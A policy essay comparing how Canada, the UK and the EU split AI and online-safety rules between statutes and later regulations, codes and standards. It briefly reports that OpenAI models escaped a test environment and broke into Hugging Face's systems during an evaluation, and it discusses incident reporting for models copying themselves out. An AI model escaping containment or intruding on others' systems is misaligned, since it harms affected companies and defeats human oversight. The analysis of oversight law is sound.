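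Recorded votes are a clearer difference between bills and regulations. When the Commons holds a recorded vote on a bill, it publishes the names of the MPs on each side, whereas cabinet discusses regulations in private. Most MPs vote with their party, so the list may reveal little about any one of them. But a recorded vote on an amendment setting the threshold at a million users would force each party to take a public position on the number before the law passed.

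The best evidence concerns pressure from the government's own members. In 2025 the British government proposed a bill with tighter rules for a disability benefit. More than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop the bill, and ministers dropped the tighter rules during the debate in July, despite their large majority. Martin and Vanberg's findings also suggest that the people whose support a government needs change its bills most often.

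Canada's majority is much smaller. With the April 2026 seat counts, three Liberals voting with the opposition could defeat the government in the House if every MP voted. On the heritage committee, a single Liberal could give an opposition amendment its sixth vote. The party's whip could replace a rebellious member before the vote, but doing that over a rule to protect suicidal users might be embarrassing. If cabinet sets the threshold by regulation, backbenchers can't threaten to vote against it.

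Writing the threshold into the Act also matters after the majority ends. Canada had minority governments from 2019 until April 2026, and it could easily have another. A minority cabinet would need opposition votes to raise a threshold in the Act, but it could raise one set in regulations without them. A majority that passes a framework bill therefore gives later governments a power they might never have been able to get from Parliament themselves.

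More scrutiny doesn't always produce a safer result, because an opposition that keeps demanding a better bill can leave companies with no legal duties for years. The first Canadian bill faced a committee that the government couldn't control, and after two and a half years it still hadn't become law. A majority government might have passed it in 2023 with most of the duties still missing. That law would have protected nobody until there were regulations, but cabinet would at least have had the power to write them.

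A majority also weakens one of the better excuses for deferral. A minority government can argue that it needs broad powers now because it may never get a second bill through, but the Liberals can't easily argue this when they hold a majority. They could set a threshold of a million users in C-34 and, if that proved wrong, change it with a short bill a year later.

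## What has the United Kingdom put off, and what powers has it taken instead?

The UK government promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so. It has instead obtained two broad powers to change online safety law by regulation, one over AI-generated content and the other over children's access to the internet. It also wants a power to suspend existing rules so that companies can try out new products, including AI.

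### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which announces a government's planned laws. But the speech was more cautious, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the list of bills that came with it didn't include one on AI.

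Eighteen months later, an MP asked for a timetable. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions. He added that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. The King's Speech of May 2026 didn't mention an AI regulation bill either.

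In a Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked his own government why it had dropped the policy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. In January, the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

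Her answer makes sense for AI in hospitals or banks, but it doesn't explain what happened to the promise, which was about a handful of developers and the models they build. Some of the risk from those models arises before anyone uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during an internal evaluation, so there was no point of use at which a sector regulator could have stepped in.

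Some peers were glad not to have a bill. Lord Young, a Conservative, argued that companies already have a commercial incentive to be safe, and that red tape helps large firms that can afford compliance departments. He cited Anthropic, which had voluntarily sent its Mythos model for a government safety evaluation. But Watson pointed out that a more profit-driven company might not be so careful. The worry about small firms is also a weak objection to a law that would apply only to a few of the largest developers.

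Other parliamentarians have proposed *private members' bills*, which rarely become law without government support. Holmes (2026), a Conservative peer, has proposed a statutory AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

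Sobel's bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that developers could use to build such a system. These could presumably include computer chips with many ordinary uses, so even this bill would leave some important choices to ministers. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

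Two parliamentary committees also asked for legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new legal framework. Solicitors Journal's *Call for evidence on AI regulation* reports that it also called for a dedicated oversight body. The government responded in November by again emphasising the existing regulators. That month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, after identifying ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

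Ministers may not agree on what a bill should contain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### What the AI Security Institute can do without a statute

Since 2023 the government has relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, which it called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The institute tests models before and after release and advises ministers. Baroness Lloyd said it had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing.

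The institute is also well funded. Its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

But all of this work depends on companies agreeing to it, as the Society for Computers and Law explains in its summary of the business committee's report. The institute can't require a company to share a model. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but neither the institute nor a minister has a specific legal power to hold back the release of a frontier model. The arrangement has worked well with companies that want the institute's help, but those are probably not the companies that most need checking.

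The institute's future is also insecure, because it is part of a government department. Tarassenko warned that a later government could repurpose it or close it overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill wasn't drawn in the ballot for debating time. Independence would protect the institute from ministers, but wouldn't by itself require companies to give it their models.

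The business committee proposed a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a release, while the institute would supply technical evidence. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. Keeping the institute out of regulation would also avoid the risk of companies losing trust in it, which the Tony Blair Institute foresaw in 2024.

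### Burnham's plan to agree international principles first

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in summer 2026, has sounded more alarmed about AI than Starmer's ministers did. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other committees, that AI was close to improving itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants international agreement on four principles: humans should keep control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good.

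Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. When MPs asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a bill. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

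This order is defensible because most frontier developers are still abroad, as the Tony Blair Institute pointed out in 2024, and a British rule that conflicted with a later agreement would need rewriting.

The main argument against waiting is how long it would take. A bill that followed the summit would arrive more than three years after the original promise, with a general election due by August 2029. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow about tenfold between Burnham's statement and the summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to begin introducing safeguards before then.

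The summit may also produce nothing, because the G20 works by consensus and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even if every member signed, the compact would bind companies only once national laws put it into effect. Britain would therefore need a bill whether the talks succeeded or failed. Burnham's list already includes incident reporting and independent checks, so Parliament could legislate for both now and adjust the details later. The business committee likewise said that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

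### Two powers over online safety law

While the frontier bill waited, ministers obtained two powers to act by regulation. Both became law on 29 April 2026.

| | Illegal AI-generated content | Children's access to internet services |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act | Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act |
| First appeared | Report stage in the Lords | The final exchanges between the two Houses |
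| What ministers can do | Amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce two kinds of harm | Choose the services, features, ages and restrictions |
| Must they use it? | No, but they must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they present draft regulations first | Yes, in whatever way they consider appropriate after a consultation |
| Position in late 2026 | Duties on chatbot providers planned | Ban on social media for under-16s announced, with regulations due by the end of the year |

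The first power followed a scandal in which people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make non-consensual sexualised images, mostly of women and children. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that Ofcom admitted it couldn't deal with the problem because the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. The government promised to close the loophole quickly.

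Section 248 added this power to the Online Safety Act as section 216A. It lets ministers "amend any provision of this Act" to deal with illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI services for serious crimes. "Amend" includes repeal, and the only section ministers cannot change is the one defining "harm".

Section 216A also lists what the regulations may include, such as duties similar to those for search engines and social media. England and Fox warned that such a list doesn't limit the power. In their view, ministers could also create criminal offences or impose new charges. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, noted that the offences could apply to users of AI tools as well as providers.

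The regulations can also let ministers set the thresholds that decide which AI services have duties. A threshold could therefore appear in neither the Act nor the regulations, much as Canada's Bill C-34 leaves its user threshold to cabinet.

In its memorandum, the UK government gave three main reasons for the power. It said that chatbots work differently from search engines and need tailored duties, that the evidence about which measures work wasn't yet available, and that regulations would avoid waiting for another suitable bill. It also argued that the power was predictable because it served only two purposes and would mostly extend duties that companies already knew. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, added that regulations would allow a full consultation on new risks.

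The power lets ministers rewrite a very large part of the Act, but only to address a fairly narrow set of harms. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist quoted by Yan, said that the powers weren't a blank cheque because they were tied to specific harms. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, thought the subject was too narrow. The amendment had to fit a bill about crime, so it couldn't deal properly with chatbots that damage mental health or encourage addiction.

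The argument about missing evidence is less convincing. Ministers had already decided that all chatbot providers should have duties on illegal content. Parliament could have put that basic duty and a start date in the Act, and left the tailoring to regulations. England and Fox also saw no clear reason, apart from administrative convenience, to extend existing duties by regulation.

Other parts of the same Act show that this was possible. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes new offences of making or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Parliament wrote those offences into the Act, along with a 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove reported intimate images.

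Ministers have been slower to use the power than their case for it suggested. Rough found in October that they hadn't used it. On 24 November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described duties on illegal content for chatbot providers as a government plan. Ofcom's survey found that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months.

### How peers turned "may" into "must"

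The second power came out of a dispute between the two Houses. Peers had amended the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to require regulations keeping under-16s off social media. The government was still consulting, so it asked MPs to replace the amendment with a broader power. Ministers would choose the age limit, the services covered and how to enforce the restrictions. England and Fox pointed out that the power could cover any website, virtual private network or AI chatbot, and that Parliament would normally settle such choices in a bill.

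Peers kept pressing for a ban, and the final Act puts more pressure on ministers than section 248 does. According to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), ministers had three months to publish a progress statement, then have a year to present the first regulations. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and present the regulations within another six months, which makes the last possible date around the end of January 2028.

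Ministers plan to move much sooner. The culture department (DCMS) says in its *Fact sheet* (2026) that they will present the first regulations by the end of 2026 and that the ban should begin in spring 2027. They intend to follow Australia's model, which covers services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and to exclude messaging services such as WhatsApp. The government also plans compulsory breaks for children using chatbots.

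England and Fox recommended finishing the consultation and then introducing a bill. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the government announced the ban by mid-June, at least six months before the likely date of the regulations. A short bill could have gone through Parliament in that time if ministers had made room for it, and MPs could have voted on adding or removing a service. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because Ofcom didn't publish its assessment of age checks until late October. But a bill would have had to wait for it only if Parliament wanted to choose the methods of checking age itself.

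On a related policy, the government committed in September to primary legislation requiring technology companies to build protections for children into devices, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026). Ministers might still drop the bill if companies act first, although Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, thought legislation almost certain.

### AI Growth Labs

The government also wants to use delegated power to relax rules. Its proposed AI Growth Lab would be a *sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a company can test a product while exempt from some of the usual rules. The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in May 2026, would create powers to run sandboxes across the economy. Baroness Lloyd said businesses could use the sandboxes to test products safely, prove what works and then expand.

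Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, warned in the June debate that this "risks becoming a Henry VIII power grab". The government suggested in its briefing notes that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. Lord Holmes, who opened the debate, warned more broadly that the government's "wait and see" approach was producing partial, piecemeal and voluntary action. In February, he had noted that the government itself thought the Growth Lab needed primary legislation.

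A temporary trial is a sensible use of delegated power, because Parliament can't pass an Act for every experiment, and the results may supply new evidence. Making the change permanent is a separate decision, because a trial can be too small to reveal rare but serious mistakes. Suppose a hospital must have a doctor check every scan that an AI system reads, and ministers suspend this rule for a trial of 3,000 scans. If the system makes a fatal mistake once in every 10,000 scans, there is about a 74% chance that the trial will show none. If ministers then dropped the rule nationally, the same system would make about 100 fatal mistakes a year across a million scans.

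People can go without a new protection when a regulation is missing, and a badly designed sandbox power could also remove protections they already have. The bill could make this less likely by listing rules that ministers can't suspend, ending every trial on a fixed date and requiring a new Act for permanent changes.

Peers were still waiting for the text of the bill on 4 June. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister saying on 16 July that the government was "bringing forward" the bill. Solicitors Journal still described the Growth Lab as a proposal after the human rights committee reported in September.

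### Why frontier developers have no equivalent duties

The government's guidance to departments says that the more significant a legal change is, the stronger the case for putting it in primary legislation. By that standard, ministers are right to want a bill for frontier developers. They applied the standard much less strictly to chatbots and children's internet access, where public pressure was stronger and bills were already passing through Parliament.

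As a result, ministers can rewrite much of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal images from a chatbot, but they would struggle to use either new power after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Section 248 doesn't give them a general power to make developers test models or keep them contained before release. Waiting for a bill preserves Parliament's right to write those duties, but the public goes without them in the meantime.

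Another bill may give the state the compulsory access that the AI Security Institute lacks. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. The government would again be adding a wide power to a bill on another subject.

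The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham's office said the government would pass it. Burnham acknowledged that it doesn't fully address the wider challenges of AI. But it would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, so the government has been willing to put a reporting duty in a bill before reaching an international agreement on one.

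## How much of the EU AI Act was left to later rules?

The EU's legislators left most of the AI Act's technical content to the European Commission, private standards bodies and a panel of outside experts, even though the Act has more than 110 articles and 14 annexes and a reputation as a finished rulebook. They did write the bans, the main duties and the maximum fines into the Act, which is far more than the UK has done for frontier developers. But some of the technical content was so late that the legislators postponed duties they had already passed.

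### What the legislators settled

Most EU laws need the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the laws and later makes many of the rules under them. The article numbers below follow the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Subject | Settled in the Act | Left for later |
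|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Ten bans, including one on social scoring | Guidelines on how to interpret them |
| High-risk systems (Article 6 and Annex III) | Two routes into the category, and a list of uses in eight areas | Changes to the list, by delegated act |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) | Duties on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | Methods of meeting the duties, in harmonised standards |
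| AI-generated content (Article 50) | Duties to inform people and mark the content | Methods of marking it, in a code of practice and guidelines |
| General-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) | Duties on developers, and a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Changes to the threshold, by delegated act; methods, in a code of practice |
| Fines (Articles 99 and 101) | Maximum amounts | Procedure for fining model developers, by implementing act |

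The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can learn from the Act alone that its product is high-risk, that it must check its training data for bias, and roughly how much it could be fined if it doesn't. But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the company would have to look elsewhere to find out how to measure accuracy and how much is enough.

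### Which parts can the Commission change?

A *delegated act* is a Commission rule that supplements an EU law or amends parts of it, so it can work like a Henry VIII power. The European Commission's *Article 97* lists all such powers in the AI Act, which are in 14 paragraphs of ten articles. The Commission can use them to change the list of high-risk uses, the contents of a system's technical documentation and the compute threshold, among other things. It can't use them to change the bans in Article 5, the safety duties in Article 55 or the maximum fines. In answers for businesses, the European Commission (2025) explains that amending the Act generally takes new legislation.

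Most of the powers are also narrow. The Commission can add a new use of AI in education or policing to Annex III if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but it can't add a ninth area, such as advertising.

These limits come partly from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows legislators to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of each power it delegates.

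The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the Court of Justice has to decide what it means. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on sea patrols that let border guards search ships, detain people on board and take them to another country. The Court held that such powers involved political choices and interfered with people's rights so seriously that only the legislators could grant them. By that reasoning, a delegated act probably couldn't abolish the duty to test the most capable models, even if the AI Act seemed to permit it. The UK has no equivalent rule, so Parliament can delegate almost anything, and it gave ministers a power over nearly the whole of the Online Safety Act.

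But Article 290 doesn't require legislators to be precise. A requirement of "appropriate" accuracy apparently satisfies it, even though whoever defines "appropriate" will decide much of what the duty means in practice.

### How Parliament and the Council can object

Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act, but neither can amend it. They have three months to object after the Commission adopts the act, and either can extend that period by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, or stop that power from renewing automatically after five years.

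This resembles the British negative procedure, because the rule goes ahead if nobody objects. But a delegated act can't take effect until the objection period ends or the European Parliament and the Council have both said they won't object, and the Commission doesn't control the European Parliament's timetable the way a British government controls that of the Commons. Vetoes are rare, but in September 2016 the European Parliament rejected Commission rules on the information sheets that small investors receive, and the Commission had to rewrite them.

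The power to change the compute threshold is an example of a limited delegation. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must update the number when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Larger training runs are a reason to raise any compute threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission had not changed this one by late July 2026.

Article 2(13), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows as an addition, lets the Commission limit many of the high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices and toys, but only where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. These are serious conditions, and Parliament and the Council keep their veto. But the Commission will make the initial judgment about whether two very different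 laws protect people equally well, and it has to decide by August 2027.

### Standards, codes and guidelines

The veto doesn't extend to the other instruments, which contain most of the practical detail.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What Parliament and governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or the Council can veto it or revoke the power |
| Implementing act | Commission | A committee of national officials can usually block it; Parliament can only ask the Commission to think again |
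| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Parliament or a government can object, but the Commission decides |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, in the case of the first code | A board of national representatives gives an opinion |
| Guidelines | Commission | The same board may advise |

An *implementing act* sets uniform conditions for applying the law. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, includes several that the Commission must adopt. These are mostly administrative and cover subjects such as regulatory sandboxes and the procedure for fines. The Commission can also use implementing acts to write *common specifications*, which are technical rules that substitute for missing or inadequate standards.

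*Harmonised standards* come mainly from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The Commission requests a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies can choose another method, but they have to prove it works.

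Guidelines have the least formal status, but they can still determine who has to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a model counts as general-purpose, using 10²³ operations as an indicative threshold. In practice, this gives the Act a second important compute threshold. Parliament can veto changes to the first, but the Commission can revise the one in the guidelines by publishing a new document. A developer could ask a court to reject the Commission's reading of the Act, but few would want to build a product that depended on winning.

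### From Article 55 to the code of practice

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means that their unusual capabilities could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. A developer can dispute this presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

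The duties take up less than a page. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission began enforcing them only a year later.

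When the EU passed the duties, developers had few standardised protocols to use. Article 56 therefore provided for a code of practice to fill in the detail until a harmonised standard existed. Neither Parliament nor the Council had originally proposed such a code. The idea apparently came from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023, in which they opposed untested rules for these models and preferred self-regulation. Negotiators added the code during closed talks between the institutions.

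The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting. It received 427 responses to a consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote the text. Most specialised in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montreal.

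The experts published three drafts and consulted on each:

- The first, in November 2024, had 36 pages and set out broad measures along with a list of systemic risks.
- The second came five weeks later and had grown to 66 pages, with specific commitments and performance indicators.
- The third, in March 2025, had 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk, and put safety, transparency and copyright in separate documents.

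The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. It cut the safety commitments to ten.

Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. There are good arguments for concentrating on those four, but this was a choice about what the law should protect people from, and no elected body voted on it.

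Twenty-six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties, but must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way and can expect more questions.

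### How much the code adds to the Act

Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework that explains how it will test for each risk and when it will consider a risk too high. Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026) point out in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, that the Act itself doesn't strictly require such a framework. The Act requires evaluation and risk assessment, and the code turns these into a documented process.

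The code also sets the deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from two to 15 days depending on what happened. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems, within five days. That is close to the hypothetical seven-day rule for a model that breaks out of its test environment. A company that hasn't signed is bound only by the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", and it could argue that taking three weeks to investigate internally was not an undue delay.

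The code also can't extend the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development. If a model escaped during testing and the company had never released it, the two provisions would conflict over whether the Act applied. Only a court or the legislators can settle that conflict, so the experts couldn't resolve it by writing a stricter commitment into the code.

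The process gave the public more chances to comment than most bills do, but developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly met them in large online sessions where few people could speak. Article 56 partly justifies this difference, since it gives developers the main role and lets everyone else "support" the process. But the experts didn't need anyone's agreement, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed, which a standards committee working by consensus could not have done.

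Parliament's representatives met the experts during each round, even though the Act gave Parliament no formal role. National regulators had no influence because hardly any existed yet. The Commission and the board of national representatives judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began.

The only stronger form of approval was "general validity", which the Commission could once have given a code through an implementing act. That would have put the code before a committee of national officials. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed this form of approval on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission can still write binding common rules if a code proves inadequate. The prospect of such rules gave developers a good reason to cooperate with the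 experts.

In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) call the code the first major attempt to turn broad AI safety principles into enforceable measures. They expect its success to depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

### The standards that didn't arrive

In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for high-risk systems by the end of April 2025. That would have left companies more than a year to prepare before most of the high-risk duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

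The standards, the guidance and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The Commission could have filled the gap with common specifications, but those weren't ready either. On 19 November 2025 it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act and delay the duties.

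The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards and other help were available, with a final date in case they never were. That would have let the Commission influence when Parliament's own rules took effect. Members of Parliament preferred fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law contains them:

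| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

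These fixed duties could legally have bound companies even without the technical details, because standards are optional. The makers of hiring software, for example, could have tested for bias by the best methods available and defended their choice to a regulator. But small companies in particular would have faced high costs and inconsistent advice, and some countries had no regulator to ask. The legislators decided that this was worse than waiting, so they postponed the duties when the standards bodies fell behind.

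The delay will also have effects after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Sixteen extra months allow more products to qualify for this exemption. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

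Unlike the high-risk rules, the rules for general-purpose models were not postponed, even though their code of practice was also late. The Act gave the experts drafting the code a deadline, they could make decisions without consensus, and the companies affected were few and rich. The high-risk standards had to cover everything from exam marking to border control.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

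The same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other systems that create child sexual abuse material. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the first ban followed global outrage over images made with Grok.

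The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. Parliament added one in its negotiating position in March 2026, and it moved through the remaining stages much faster than the original Act had. Some of the dates for the original Act come from European Sources Online.

| Stage | Original AI Act | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2021 | March 2026, in Parliament's position |
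| Informal agreement | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's approval | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2026 |

The original Act took 39 months to go from proposal to publication, while the ban took about four months. People could rely on the ban less than nine months after the European Parliament asked for it. The UK responded to the same scandal with a power to regulate chatbots, but no duties had been imposed under it by late November 2026.

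The legislators also spelled out the difficult part of the ban. A developer breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the law if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes, and the developer hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The preamble gives examples of these measures, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. It ties "adequate" to the state of the art, so the methods can change with the technology.

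This time, the duty applies before the more detailed guidance is final. The Commission published draft guidelines only when the ban began to apply, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that comments are open until 8 January 2027. The developer of an ordinary image generator may reasonably complain that it doesn't know exactly which safeguards are enough, but the developer of an app made solely to undress people in photographs doesn't need guidance to know that the app is illegal.

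Some AI safety rules would take longer to pass than the four months this ban took. The ban was added to a law that was already in progress and that legislators badly wanted to finish before 2 August. It was also short, and almost nobody would defend the apps in public. A duty to let outside auditors examine frontier models would meet far more resistance from companies and probably from the US government.

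Fast legislation can also work against safety. The legislators needed only eight months to postpone the high-risk duties. A duty in primary law can still be removed or delayed, but only if Parliament and the Council vote for the change in public.

The ban was also harder to enforce than to pass. The day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). By then, the Commission had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

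### Should experts and standards bodies write these rules?

Critics of European standard-setting object first to who takes part. Committees work by consensus among volunteers, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities or trade unions can afford. Outsiders also have difficulty examining the resulting standards, because standards bodies normally sell them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give two non-profit groups free access to standards on toy safety, because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

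A more basic objection is that many technical questions are partly political. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Statisticians can measure the gap and how certain it is. But whether the gap is acceptable depends on how much unfairness society will tolerate, and a standards committee has no special authority on that.

The code of practice attracted similar criticism. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025), an analysis of the draft, looked for "hidden policy choices" in its ambiguous wording. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the rules on general-purpose models as a hasty addition to the Act. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the code, because so many people were involved. The experts wrote it, companies signed it and the Commission judged it adequate, but nobody held a formal vote. Until July 2030, the experts need the AI Office's permission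 to discuss details of the drafting.

The usual defense of leaving rules for later is that legislators could not have written them themselves. heise online's *AI regulation* reports that legislators had "largely outsourced" the question of how to deal with the models' risks because they thought a legal text was unsuitable for such varied models and problems. Another reason is that research on evaluations is still under way, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, which argues that the code should become more detailed as understanding improves.

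This reply is convincing about testing methods, but much less so about some other parts of the code. Legislators didn't need mature testing methods to decide whether discrimination belonged among the main systemic risks, or how many days a company should have to report an escaped model. California and New York both put a reporting deadline in their statutes. Even the AI Office seemed unsure where such decisions belonged. In a note on the second draft, it suggested that some of the material on what counts as a systemic risk might fit better in its own guidelines, which Parliament wouldn't have voted on either.

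The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years. A new group of experts could lengthen the five-day deadline to 30 days, and if the Commission still considered the code adequate, neither Parliament nor the Council could veto the change.

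## How do South Korea, Japan and Australia divide the work between statute and later rules?

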